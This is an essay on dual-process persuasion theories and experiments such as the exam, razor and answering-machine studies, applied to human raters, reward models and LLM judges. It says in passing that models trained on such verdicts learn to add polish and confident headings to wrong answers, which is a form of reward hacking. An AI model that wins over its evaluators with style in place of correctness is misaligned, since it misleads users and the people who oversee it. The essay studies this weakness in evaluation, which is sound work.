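# Dual-process persuasion theory and when peripheral cues decide a judge's verdict

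## Two theories of how people judge an argument

Dual-process theories of persuasion explain when people change their minds because of the arguments they hear, and when they go by something else, such as who is speaking or how long the speech is. The two leading theories since the early 1980s have been Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model. Even Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who set out to replace both, credit them with inspiring most of the persuasion research of their time. Psychologists built the theories to explain how people respond to advertisements, speeches and campus policies, but people who judge the output of AI systems face a similar task.

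Suppose a rater has to pick the better of two AI answers to a question about the right dose of a drug for a child. The rater is the judge, though an AI model could also do the job, and the choice is the verdict. Answer A is correct and consists of three plain sentences and a short calculation. Answer B gets the dose wrong by a factor of two, but it fills a page, with headings, a confident tone and a mention of national guidelines. A is better in argument quality, which is how well an answer's content supports its conclusion. However, B has stronger peripheral cues, which are features that can move a verdict without any weighing of the arguments. Its length, headings and tone are style cues, which lie in wording and layout. The mention of guidelines is a source cue, which concerns who made or endorsed the claim.

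Developers use verdicts like this one to train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer collects many such comparisons from paid raters and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater will choose. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This process checks the answers for accuracy only if the raters do. If raters pick answers like B often enough, the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers with headings and a confident tone, and the original model learns to write that way.

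Developers also use LLM judges to compare answers. These are large language models that receive a question and one or more answers and return a grade or a preference. An LLM judge costs far less than a person and works in seconds, so developers use them to rank models, filter training data and stand in for human raters during training. Anything that biases an LLM judge toward wrong answers then affects every comparison it makes.

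AI debate is a proposed way to answer questions that a judge could not settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and attack each other's case, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who won. A true claim should be easier to defend than a false one when an opponent is looking for flaws. But this depends on the judge following the arguments, because a judge who goes by fluency will choose the better speaker even if that speaker's answer is false.

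### The elaboration likelihood model

Persuasion research before 1980 mostly assumed that a message works because the audience attends to it, understands it and remembers it. But people can learn a message without changing their attitude, and can change their attitude without learning its content, as Petty and Briñol (2008) recount in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*. A later theory held that whether a message persuades depends on whether the thoughts it prompts are mostly favourable or unfavourable. This covered only people who were thinking about the message, and numerous studies had shown attitudes changing in people who were not. Petty and Cacioppo proposed their model to explain attitude change in both groups.

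Its central quantity is elaboration, the amount of thinking a judge does about the content of the arguments. The central route is the high end of this scale, where the judge's thoughts about the arguments decide the verdict. The peripheral route is the low end, where cues decide it through simple association or a rule of thumb. Elaboration depends on motivation, meaning how much the judge wants to reach a correct verdict, and on ability, meaning whether the judge has the knowledge, attention and time to assess the content. High elaboration needs both. For example, a conscientious rater who knows no pharmacology cannot check the dose, and a pharmacist who earns a few cents per comparison may not be motivated to check it.

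When people are less motivated or less able to think about a message, cues count for more and argument quality counts for less. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman found this pattern in 1981 when they varied how much an issue mattered to participants. More thinking makes a strong message more persuasive and a weak one less persuasive, so it does not follow that people who think more are easier or harder to persuade in general.

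Experimenters use this to measure whether people attend to an argument's content. They give some people strong arguments and others weak arguments for the same conclusion, then compare the resulting attitudes. A large difference shows that people were attending to the content, and no difference suggests that they were not. In these experiments, an argument counts as strong if people who think about it respond with mostly favourable thoughts, whether or not it is true. This is a problem when applying the method to AI answers, because a wrong answer with a clever, subtly broken derivation has high argument quality in this sense, and a judge following the central route can still choose it.

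Petty and Cacioppo also predicted that attitudes formed through the central route last longer, resist counterargument better and guide behaviour more. These differences matter a good deal to an advertiser but much less when a rater's single click is stored for training, because a verdict based on a glance at the headings then has the same effect on training as one based on an hour of checking.

In this model, the same feature can serve as a cue or as an argument, depending on the situation. Petty and Briñol describe five things that any feature of a persuasive situation can do: serve as a simple cue, serve as an argument, change how much people think, bias the direction of their thoughts, or change how much confidence they have in those thoughts. When people are hardly thinking, a source's expertise is a cue, and it sways them regardless of the quality of the arguments. When they are thinking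 a moderate amount, facts about the source can affect whether they start reading closely. Priester and Petty showed in 1995 that people examine a message more carefully when they doubt the source's trustworthiness than when the source is clearly trustworthy. When people are already thinking hard, a fact about the source may be real evidence (an endorser's good looks are some evidence for a beauty product), or it may bias how they read the rest.

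The least obvious of the five effects is that a source can change how confident readers are in their own thoughts about a message. Tormala, Briñol and Petty gave readers a strong or a weak message in favour of a new painkiller called Confrin. The readers then learned that the information came from either a federal agency that researches medical products or a class report by a 14-year-old. The agency produced more favourable attitudes than the schoolchild after the strong message, but less favourable ones after the weak message. Readers who had thought badly of the message trusted that opinion more once they knew that the information was reliable. In a further study, the same researchers found this effect only when the source information came after the message. Source information that comes first biases the thoughts themselves. So it may matter whether a rater learns which company's model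 wrote an answer before or after reading it, although these experiments did not involve AI answers.

The effect of length can also depend on how much thought people give a message. Those who give it little thought tend to count its arguments, so extra weak reasons make it more persuasive. The same reasons make it less persuasive to people who weigh each argument. Answer B's page of text could therefore win over a hurried rater but put off a careful one.

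### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, developed a similar theory by starting from the effort that thinking takes. She distinguished systematic processing, in which people examine the content and judge whether it supports the conclusion, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule such as "experts are right" or "people generally agree with people they like". Relying on a rule saves effort, but it sometimes leads people to accept or reject a conclusion they would have judged differently after a closer look. Chaiken proposed that people process systematically when they care more about reaching a reliable judgment than about saving effort, and heuristically when the reverse is true. Her examples of reliability mattering more include judgments that affect other people, such as jurors' verdicts. Two experiments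 in the paper varied whether students expected to discuss an issue or how much it concerned them, and the results supported her proposal.

Later versions of the theory defined this balance more exactly. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) describes two points on a scale of confidence: the judge's actual confidence in a verdict, and the sufficiency threshold, which is the confidence the judge wants before stopping. People prefer the mode that takes less effort, so they first try to close the gap with heuristics. If a gap remains and they are able to, they examine the content until their actual confidence reaches the threshold.

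Suppose the rater in the dosing example wants to be 80 per cent sure. If B's layout and its mention of guidelines bring the rater to 85 per cent, the rater stops and never looks at the calculation in A. If they bring the rater to only 60 per cent, the rater reads some more. A reassuring cue therefore both favours an answer and removes the reason to check it. One can get a judge to read more by raising the threshold, for instance by attaching consequences to mistakes, or by lowering the judge's actual confidence, for instance by removing or contradicting the cue.

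Some evidence supports the confidence part of this account. In a 1991 experiment, Maheswaran and Chaiken gave people a task of high or low importance and a message whose content agreed or clashed with the available cue. People with the important task did a lot of systematic processing either way. People with the unimportant task did so only when the content clashed with the cue. A confidence gap explains this result, because the clash lowered confidence and so opened the gap. A simple split between motivated and unmotivated judges would not predict it. But a reader has to take in some of the content to notice a clash. A wrong dose in a well-formatted table may look like everything around it, and an error like that will not set off this process.

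The theory offers three hypotheses about what happens when both kinds of processing take place. The outcome depends on how the cue relates to the content.

- **Additivity.** When the cue and the content point the same way, each contributes to the verdict. A respected source with good arguments does better than the arguments would alone.
- **Attenuation.** When the content contradicts the cue, systematic processing can weaken or cancel the cue's influence. The judge has seen for themselves that the expert's arguments are poor.
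- **Bias.** The cue changes what the judge expects of the arguments and so how the judge interprets them. This is most likely when the content is ambiguous, as Chaiken and Maheswaran found in 1994 with a mixed description of a new product.

The bias hypothesis matters most for anyone hoping that more careful judges will solve the problem, because under this hypothesis the cue influences judges through their careful thinking. A study by Darke and colleagues, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, shows this mechanism with no arguments present. Students learned that 80 per cent of their fellow students supported, or opposed, a plan for comprehensive exams. Those who would have to sit the exams had thoughts that leaned towards the majority view, and these thoughts then shaped their attitudes. Students whom the plan would not affect just moved with the majority. Thinking harder did not free the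 affected students from cues, but it made them better at telling a good cue from a bad one. They gave more weight to a poll of 1,000 people than to a poll of ten, while the unaffected students followed either.

Chaiken and her colleagues later added two motives to the judge's desire to be right: defending a view the judge already holds and making a good impression on others. Either motive can lead to heuristic or systematic processing, and both make that processing selective. In a 1996 study by Chen and colleagues, people who expected to discuss an issue with a partner first read stories that made them think about either being accurate or getting along. The two groups listed equally many thoughts about a balanced essay on the issue, but those who had read about getting along ended up much closer to the partner's supposed opinion. A rater whose pay or standing depends on agreeing with other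 raters might have a similar motive, which measuring effort alone would not reveal.

### Where the models differ

Chaiken and Ledgerwood say the main difference between the theories is whether the two kinds of processing can happen at once. They describe the elaboration likelihood model as treating its central and peripheral routes as mutually exclusive, while the heuristic-systematic model allows heuristic and systematic processing to occur together and affect each other. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) draw the same contrast in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*.

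This seems to overstate the distance between the two theories. Petty and Briñol allow source expertise to serve as an argument, bias thoughts and increase confidence, all when people are thinking hard. They also cite the same 1994 experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood use to support the bias hypothesis. Both camps accept that a cue can sway someone who is thinking hard, but they disagree about how. In the heuristic-systematic model, such a person may still apply the rule "experts are right", which has its own effect on the verdict. In the elaboration likelihood model, expertise affects this person's verdict through their thinking. An experimenter can try to separate the two explanations by asking people to list their thoughts and checking whether those thoughts account for the cue's effect. This test is rough, since people may not write down everything that influenced them.

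The models also have different implications for designing a judging task. Petty and Cacioppo's model emphasizes the conditions that raise or lower elaboration, such as personal relevance and distraction. Chaiken's adds a stopping rule, which implies that a judge with the skill and the time may still stop early if the cues are reassuring enough.

Kruglanski and Thompson doubt that there are two processes. Their alternative, the unimodel, treats cues and arguments as evidence from which people reason to a conclusion in the same way. "An expert wrote this" and "the calculation gives 40 milligrams" are then premises of the same type, and their effect depends on whether the judge is willing and able to use them. If so, a source cue that is hard to interpret should behave like an argument, and a glaring error should behave like a cue. This is a good objection to any fixed list of "cue features",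 but it does not undermine the practical prediction, because in most judging tasks the name and the layout are easy to take in while the error is hard to spot.

Applying this work to AI requires some caution. The classic experiments measured attitudes towards one message on a rating scale, whereas a rater chooses between two. Vonschallen and colleagues note that these theories typically deal with messages from human senders. Using an AI judge departs further from the original setting. Researchers can vary how much text the judge writes before its verdict, or what evidence it receives, but these changes correspond to changes in elaboration or ability only by analogy. The theories define motivation as something a person wants, which has no settled counterpart in an AI model.

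### A notation for cue dominance

A small formula helps to keep the predictions apart. It is an illustration only: neither theory contains it, and the numbers below come from no experiment. Let P(A) and P(B) be the probabilities that the judge chooses A or B. Then

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = w_q × Δq + w_c × Δc

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A. It is zero when the judge is equally likely to choose either answer, and positive when the judge leans towards A. Δq is the argument quality of A minus that of B, and Δc is the same difference for the cue. The weights w_q and w_c say how much each difference counts with this judge, and both depend on elaboration. As elaboration falls, w_q shrinks and w_c grows. (Reward models usually relate scores to choices through the same kind of curve, so a rater's w_c can pass into the reward model as points for polish.)

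In the dosing example, suppose A is 2 units better in quality and 3 units worse in polish, so Δq = 2 and Δc = −3. A judge at high elaboration has w_q = 1.5 and w_c = 0.3. The log-odds are 3.0 − 0.9 = 2.1, and the judge picks the correct answer 89 per cent of the time. A judge at low elaboration, given the same answers, has w_q = 0.3 and w_c = 0.8. The log-odds are 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.8, and the judge picks the correct answer 14 per cent of the time. If the weights change linearly with elaboration, the judge is equally likely to pick either answer slightly below the midpoint between low and high elaboration.

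The low-elaboration judge shows cue dominance, meaning that changing the cue moves the verdict more than changing the argument quality does. Here, w_c × |Δc| = 2.4 and w_q × |Δq| = 0.6. The sizes of the differences matter as much as the weights. An experimenter who compares a very strong argument with a very weak one, but varies the source only from professor to lecturer, will almost never find cue dominance, whoever the judges are.

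The formula fits the elaboration likelihood model's trade-off better than it fits Chaiken's hypotheses. Attenuation would make w_c depend on conflict as well as elaboration, so that it drops towards zero when a careful judge sees the content contradict the cue and keeps some value when the two agree. Bias needs an extra term because the cue changes the quality difference the judge perceives. Suppose both answers are murky and the content favours A by only 1 unit. With the high-elaboration weights and no bias, the log-odds are 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6, and A wins 65 per cent of the time. Now suppose B's polish makes its murky passages read better, so that the judge perceives a quality difference of −0.2 instead of 1. The log-odds fall to −0.3 − 0.9 = −1.2, and A wins 23 per cent of the time. The judge is thinking as hard as before, but the high weight on quality now applies to a misjudged difference.

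A cue is not harmful in itself. In the table, the quality difference stays at 2 in favour of A, and only the polish changes.

| Chance of choosing the correct answer | Polish favours the correct answer (Δc = 3) | Equal polish (Δc = 0) | Polish favours the wrong answer (Δc = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High elaboration | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| Low elaboration | 95% | 65% | 14% |

A cue lowers accuracy when it favours the worse answer and raises it when it favours the better one. The gain is largest for the low-elaboration judge, whose accuracy rises from 65 to 95 per cent. That matches a careful judge with no cue, so a test set in which the good answers are also the polished ones could not distinguish the two judges. With these numbers, and assuming one answer is always more polished, the cue helps the low-elaboration judge overall if it favours the correct answer in more than about 62 per cent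 of pairs. Training a model on such verdicts can reduce how often polish favours the correct answer, because polish is easy to add to a wrong answer and the model is rewarded for adding it.

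## The comprehensive-exam experiment: what motivation changes

Both theories predict that judges who care more about being right will give more weight to the arguments and less to the source. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested this in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* by varying how much a proposal would affect the people judging it, which they called involvement. Motivation can also be raised through pay or accountability.

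The participants, 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, sat in separate cubicles and listened to a recorded speech over headphones. The speaker argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers said that a new chancellor was collecting ideas for policy changes, and that the psychology department was helping to rate the tapes for broadcast quality. Nobody told the students to assess the arguments. They reported their own views of the exam afterwards, supposedly because those views might affect their ratings of the tape.

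Half of the students read that the changes would take effect the following year, so the exam would apply to them, and the other half read that the changes were ten years away. Half heard strong arguments based on statistics and other data, such as the claim that the exam had reversed a decline in standardized test scores at other universities. The rest heard weak arguments based on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken a similar exam and now held a prestigious academic post. Half believed that the speech came from a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a report by a local high-school class. Combining these three divisions made eight groups. Every student heard the same speaker give eight arguments, and the speeches were equally long.

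### The results

The table shows the average attitude towards the exam in each group, in standard deviations. Higher numbers are more favourable.

| When the exam would start, and source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years, high-school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

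Among students who would face the exam, those who heard strong arguments averaged 0.625 and those who heard weak ones averaged −0.48, a difference of about 1.11. Those whose source was the commission averaged 0.13 and those whose source was the school class averaged 0.015, a difference of about 0.12. When the exam was ten years away, the difference was only about 0.34 for argument quality and about 0.71 for the source.

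Judging by the averages, the source therefore seems to have mattered more than the quality of the arguments when involvement was low. Weak arguments from the commission (0.25) even did better than strong arguments from the school class (−0.12), but that difference was not statistically significant and may well be due to chance.

Cue dominance also requires that the source matter more than the arguments, and Petty and colleagues did not report a test of that. At low involvement, the source effect was 0.71 and the argument effect was 0.34. This difference of 0.37 is weak evidence, because their published statistics imply that its standard error is roughly 0.3. The evidence that arguments mattered more at high involvement is much stronger, because the argument effect exceeded the source effect by 0.99, or about three standard errors.

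The researchers tested whether each effect changed with involvement. The effect of argument quality was larger at high involvement (p < .02), and the effect of the source was larger at low involvement, though this result only just passed the usual threshold of p < .05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if involvement had no influence.) Comparing each effect across levels of involvement is more informative than comparing the source with the arguments, because whether the source beats the arguments also depends on how sharply each was varied. The tapes and source labels were the same at both levels of involvement, so a change in an effect points to a change in the weight that students gave to the arguments or the source.

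The difference between the sources was fairly mild. On an 11-point scale, students rated the author's qualifications at 6.8 for the commission and 5.7 for the school class, while they rated the quality of the strong arguments at 8.9 and the weak ones at 4.5. A starker contrast between sources might have made the cue dominate more clearly. The arguments changed the ratings of the author more than the source label did. Students who heard the strong arguments rated the author at 7.6, and those who heard the weak ones gave a 4.9.

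Petty and colleagues also compared these groups with 18 students who heard no speech and averaged −0.18, though they tested these students about two years later. Only the two groups who heard strong arguments for an exam starting next year were reliably more favourable than the students who heard no speech.

The experiment's main weakness is that it did not measure elaboration directly. Students who expected the exam next year remembered no more of the arguments than the others, and memory for the arguments had almost no correlation with attitudes. The researchers concluded that evaluating arguments matters more than memorizing them. That is plausible, but it leaves the larger effect of argument quality itself as the evidence that these students thought more.

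### When the number of arguments is a cue

Chaiken had published a similar experiment a year earlier, with better measures of thinking but a less convincing manipulation of content. Students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised undergraduates or called them irresponsible and immature. He then gave either two or six arguments for one of two proposals: that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, or that the university should adopt a trimester system. Students expected to discuss either that proposal or a different one at a later session.

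Among students who expected to discuss the proposal, six arguments changed opinions significantly more than two did, and the administrator's likability had no significant effect. Among the others, likability had a significant effect and the number of arguments did not. The pattern resembles the exam result, but an effect can be significant in only one group without differing much between the two. Direct tests of whether the effects differed between the groups gave p-values of .24 and .25, and Chaiken acknowledged that the differences were statistically weak.

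The measures of thinking give her account more support. Students who expected to discuss the proposal spent longer reading and remembered more of the arguments. Their opinion change was also more closely correlated with their favourable thoughts about the message (.41, compared with .20 for the other students).

Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can itself be a cue, so Chaiken's motivated students might have relied on one cue and her unmotivated students on another. This is why every speech in the exam experiment had eight arguments. It is a strong objection to treating the number of arguments as a measure of content, but it does not explain why motivated students would prefer that cue, or why their thoughts about the message predicted their opinions.

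In Chaiken's experiment, when students who expected a discussion read six arguments, the likable administrator did no better than the unlikable one. When they read only two, opinions moved by 2.20 points for the likable administrator and 0.48 for the unlikable one, though the statistical support for this pattern was marginal (p < .10). Chaiken suggested, citing a related result in her second experiment, that people who want to judge the content may fall back on the source when the content gives them too little to go on. A conscientious rater choosing between two answers that show no reasoning could be in the same position.

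That second experiment had 80 students and showed a significant interaction between involvement and message type. However, it compared one argument from a likable speaker with five from an unlikable speaker, so it cannot separate the effect of the source from that of the arguments.

*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) applied the exam design to advertising and got clearer results. In the study, 160 students looked through a booklet of advertisements that included one for an invented disposable razor called Edge. Some students expected to choose a razor as a free gift and read that Edge would soon be on sale in their area. Others expected to choose a toothpaste and read that Edge would be on sale only on the East Coast. The strong version of the advertisement described a better blade and a handle that would not slip. The weak version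 said, among other things, that the razor floated in water. The endorsers were either two famous athletes or ordinary people from Bakersfield, California.

This time both interactions with involvement were clearly significant. The table compares the three experiments. Each number is a difference between group averages, so the numbers are meant to be compared across a row, not down a column.

| Experiment and scale | Arguments, high involvement | Source, high involvement | Arguments, low involvement | Source, low involvement |
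|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty and colleagues, exam (standard deviations) | 1.11 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Chaiken, first experiment (15-point scale) | 1.70 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 1.39 |
| Petty and colleagues, razor (scale from −4 to 4) | 3.12 | −0.22 | 0.86 | 1.11 |

Arguments still significantly affected students who were not going to choose a razor, so low involvement did not make them ignore the content. The athletes improved these students' attitudes towards Edge but did not significantly affect how likely they said they were to buy it, while argument quality affected both. If a rater's choice between two answers is more like a purchase than an attitude, experiments on attitudes may overstate the effect of a cue, although the students only stated an intention to buy.

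### Does the result hold up?

Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, combined 38 studies and argued that researchers had used the word "involvement" for three different things. Outcome-relevant involvement, the type in the exam experiment, occurs when an issue affects someone's ability to get what they want. Value-relevant involvement links an issue, such as abortion, to a person's lasting values. Impression-relevant involvement is concern about how one's opinion will look to others. Johnson and Eagly put Chaiken's first experiment here because her students expected to discuss their views.

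Only outcome-relevant involvement produced the pattern the elaboration likelihood model predicts. Involved people were more persuaded by strong arguments than uninvolved people were, by 0.31 standard deviations, and less persuaded by weak ones, by 0.26. With value-relevant involvement, they were less persuaded overall, by 0.48, and strong arguments only reduced their resistance. With impression-relevant involvement, they were slightly less persuaded, by 0.17, whether the arguments were strong or weak. A judge can therefore care deeply about a verdict without becoming more sensitive to argument quality. Someone who rates AI answers about abortion, for example, may have high value-relevant involvement.

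Even for outcome-relevant involvement, the result depended on who ran the study. Petty, Cacioppo and their collaborators found the predicted pattern, as did one other study whose first author had also trained at Ohio State University. In studies by other researchers, involvement had an average effect close to zero for both strong and weak arguments. Johnson and Eagly checked whether the first group had used a sharper contrast between strong and weak arguments, and found that it had not. They also suggested that the first group may have made involvement feel more real, or may have been less inclined to publish weak results. They could not properly test whether involvement felt more real because 40 per cent of the studies lacked a suitable check on it.

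Johnson and Eagly added that they were not testing the elaboration likelihood model. They had measured the effect of involvement for each type of argument, whereas Petty and Cacioppo considered it more important to measure the effect of argument quality at each level of involvement. But both approaches give the same interaction. In the exam experiment, involvement raised the average for strong arguments by about 0.49 and lowered the average for weak ones by about 0.29. Those changes add up to 0.77 before rounding, which is how much the effect of argument quality grew. If involvement changes neither average, that effect cannot grow. The null results from other laboratories are therefore a problem for the claim about motivation.

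Prior knowledge may explain some of the inconsistency. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a Purdue University dissertation that Eagly supervised, reports two experiments in which involvement increased the effect of argument quality only among people who knew little about the topic. The suggested reason is that their attitudes are less settled, so a new argument can change them more easily.

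A later meta-analysis, *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), examined the other half of the prediction, that motivation weakens the effect of the source. It combined 54 data sets from studies that compared a credible source with one that was not credible. When people already had an attitude towards the issue, the credible source had an advantage of 0.31 standard deviations if the issue mattered little to them and 0.33 if it mattered a lot. When people were forming a new attitude, the advantages were 0.62 and 0.73, though the 0.73 comes from only two data sets. Neither comparison shows the drop expected from the exam experiment.

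This does not directly refute the earlier result, because Kumkale and colleagues classified studies by how much their topics would matter to participants, so the studies they compared differed in other ways too. They also included only studies that measured attitudes at least twice, which excluded the exam experiment. Their clearest finding was that the source had its largest effect, 0.75, on people who had neither an attitude towards the issue nor much knowledge of it, compared with 0.46 for people who had no attitude but knew more. A rater who sees two answers to an unfamiliar question has no earlier opinion to rely on, and so resembles the first group more than the students in many persuasion experiments did.

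Researchers have also studied motivation as a personality trait called need for cognition, the degree to which someone enjoys effortful thinking. Petty and colleagues suggested in 1981 that it would influence which route people follow. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project in which many laboratories repeated published experiments, did not find that people with a high need for cognition responded more to argument quality. Luttrell, Petty and Xu argued in 2017 that the project's procedure was poorly suited to detecting the effect, which they found with a revised procedure but not with the project's. Ebersole and colleagues then repeated this comparison at several sites. They also found the effect with the revised procedure, but it was much smaller, and they could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the one in Many Labs 3.

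The follow-up suggests a modest effect. It provides little evidence about what happens when someone tries to make a judge more motivated, because experimenters measure need for cognition and cannot assign it, and people who enjoy thinking may also be better at it.

Together, these studies support a narrower claim than the exam experiment does alone. Personal consequences can make people more sensitive to argument quality, but the size of the change varies a lot between laboratories. It is less certain that motivation reduces the influence of the source.

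### Can people use both?

Stiff (1985), in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, read the elaboration likelihood model as saying that people choose between processing the arguments and processing the cues. He questioned why a highly involved person could not put in more effort and process both. Stiff preferred Daniel Kahneman's theory of attention, in which mental capacity is elastic and people can divide it between tasks. From this he predicted that as involvement rises, the effect of the arguments should keep growing, while the effect of the source should grow at first and then shrink.

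His meta-analysis supported both predictions. The average correlation between supporting information in a message and people's attitudes was .12 at low involvement, .18 at medium involvement and .30 at high involvement. The effect of source credibility rose and then fell as involvement increased. But the result for supporting information fits either theory, so the case against Petty and Cacioppo depends on the result for source credibility, which came from only ten estimates. Stiff warned that these were a tiny part of the research on credibility. Most of the studies had not manipulated involvement, so he had five doctoral students estimate how much participants would have cared about each topic. Some of the studies also varied the number of arguments, so the objection to Chaiken's first experiment applies to them too.

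Petty and his colleagues replied in 1987 that their model had never limited people to one type of information. Petty and Cacioppo had written a year earlier that elaboration lies on a continuum, and people in the middle can use both cues and arguments. A rise in the source's influence at medium involvement also fits the model, since the source can affect how closely such people read.

This is a fair reply to the charge that people must choose, although the 1981 paper does describe involvement as determining which route people will follow. But it also makes the model harder to refute. In an earlier shampoo study, which Petty and colleagues describe in the razor paper, the endorsers' attractiveness mattered just as much at high involvement as at low. The researchers had not expected this, and reasoned afterwards that the endorsers' hair may have been evidence of how well the shampoo worked,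 and so an argument instead of a cue. That may be right, but almost any cue that influences a careful judge could be explained this way. For the razor study, they dealt with the problem properly by checking in advance that most people considered the endorsers' fame irrelevant to the quality of a razor. Someone who tests raters or LLM judges could likewise establish beforehand whether a feature is evidence of a correct answer.

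### What makes an argument strong

Petty and Cacioppo classified their arguments as strong or weak by how other students had reacted to them in a pretest. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe pointed out that this makes one of the model's main predictions, that people who are thinking hard will find strong arguments more persuasive, nearly true by definition. If an experiment found otherwise, researchers would keep the prediction and conclude that they had misjudged the arguments or how hard people were thinking. O'Keefe compared the finding to reporting that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried" (quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, 2002).

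O'Keefe is right about that prediction, but the exam experiment tested more than that. The definition doesn't guarantee that argument quality will matter less, or the source more, when the exam is ten years away. In some laboratories, the result for argument quality was different. The bigger problem with the definition is that an argument it counts as strong can still support a false conclusion.

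This problem is hard to see in the original materials, because their strong arguments really were better. For *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, two judges examined 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments with a standard list of critical questions, such as whether an effect has other plausible explanations. About 3 per cent of the answers counted against the strong arguments and 25 per cent against the weak ones. Students who thought about the exam therefore tended to side with the better case, but this was due to the materials, not the theory.

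The strong and weak arguments also differed in more than one way. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguished argument strength (how likely a proposal is to lead to a certain outcome) from argument valence (how desirable that outcome is). For example, higher starting salaries are more desirable than more parental support, even if an exam is equally likely to produce either. Participants noticed that Petty and Cacioppo's arguments differed in valence but not that they differed in strength.

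The 2002 paper also reports an experiment that varied strength and kept valence the same. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read about an oral exam for graduating students, which would start either at their own university the next year or at another university in about ten years. All read that grades had risen by 34 per cent at a university with such an exam. The weak version added that this university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period, which could explain the rise just as well. The claim that the exam improved teaching came either from the education ministry or from a teacher, who was unlikely to be impartial.

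These flaws made no difference to attitudes, even among students who would have to take the exam. With only 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The students' written thoughts are better evidence, because only 2 of the 302 mentioned any of the flaws. Almost all the students seem to have failed to notice the flaws, rather than weighing them and deciding to overlook them.

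Areni and Lutz suggested that judging whether a proposal would have an effect takes more motivation and ability than judging whether the effect would be welcome. If so, the exam experiment may overstate how much motivation helps people judge AI answers. Students could see that some of the benefits in its weak arguments were not worth having. A rater usually has to find out whether an answer is correct, and an incorrect answer can describe exactly the result the user wants.

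## The answering-machine experiment: motivated judges and ambiguous evidence

The exam and razor experiments used arguments that were clearly strong or clearly weak, so anyone who thought about them had a reason to lean one way. In many judging tasks, the evidence is less clear-cut. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) gave motivated people mixed evidence and found that its source affected how they interpreted it.

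Participants read a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100. As Chaiken and Ledgerwood recount, some learned that they were among only a few respondents, that their opinions would carry a lot of weight, and that the machine would be available in their area. The others learned that they were part of a large group, individual opinions were unimportant, and the machine would be available elsewhere. This goes further than the exam experiment, because the first group had a say in the outcome as well as a stake in it. A rater who knows that a developer will train a model on their verdicts also has a say in the outcome.

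The description supposedly came either from Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products, or from a promotional pamphlet by Kmart, a discount chain. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture of the two. Combining these three divisions made twelve groups. After reading the description, participants rated the XT-100 and then listed their thoughts about it.

### What each group went by

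When the task was unimportant, people liked the XT-100 more if the description came from Consumer Reports, and the quality of the arguments made no difference. Their listed thoughts did not account for the effect of the source, so they seem to have based their verdict directly on the belief that Consumer Reports is reliable. They relied on a cue even more clearly than the unmotivated students in the razor experiment, on whom arguments still had some effect.

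It is also hard to reconcile with Maheswaran and Chaiken's 1991 experiment, in which people with an unimportant task did examine the content when it clashed with the cue. Weak arguments from Consumer Reports are such a clash, but perhaps the readers in 1994 took in too little of the description to notice it.

When the task was important, the result depended on whether the arguments were clear and whether they agreed with the source.

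| Task | Arguments | What affected attitudes | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimportant | Strong, weak or ambiguous | The source, directly | None of the three, since people hardly examined the content |
| Important | Clear, and at odds with the source | The arguments, through people's thoughts | Attenuation |
| Important | Clear, and in line with the source | The arguments, through people's thoughts, and the source, directly | Additivity |
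| Important | Ambiguous | The arguments, through people's thoughts, and the source, both directly and through those thoughts | Bias |

The average attitudes alone cannot show that motivated readers of clear arguments used the source only when it agreed with the content. Suppose that strong arguments raise attitudes by 1 point and weak ones lower them by 1 point. Suppose also that Consumer Reports adds another 0.3 when the arguments are strong, Kmart subtracts another 0.3 when they are weak, and the source otherwise has no effect. Strong arguments then average 1.3 from Consumer Reports and 1.0 from Kmart, while weak ones average −1.0 from Consumer Reports and −1.3 from Kmart. The averages would be the same if strong arguments raised attitudes by 1.15, weak ones lowered them by 1.15, and Consumer Reports always added 0.15 and Kmart always subtracted 0.15.

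The evidence that attenuation gives way to additivity therefore has to come from the thought listings, or from extra groups who learn nothing about the source. Kruglanski and Thompson report in *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999) that Chaiken and two colleagues recommended such groups in 1989, because half the groups in the usual design pair a source with arguments that contradict it. The bias hypothesis is easier to test. Everyone with the ambiguous description read the same mixture of arguments, so if those who thought the description came from Consumer Reports had more favourable thoughts about the machine, the source must be responsible.

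### Separating a direct effect from biased thoughts

Chaiken and Maheswaran scored each person's favourable and unfavourable thoughts about specific features of the XT-100, leaving out thoughts about the source. A thought such as "Consumer Reports is usually right" doesn't show how someone interpreted the description, and counting it would have made the use of a simple rule of thumb look like biased reading.

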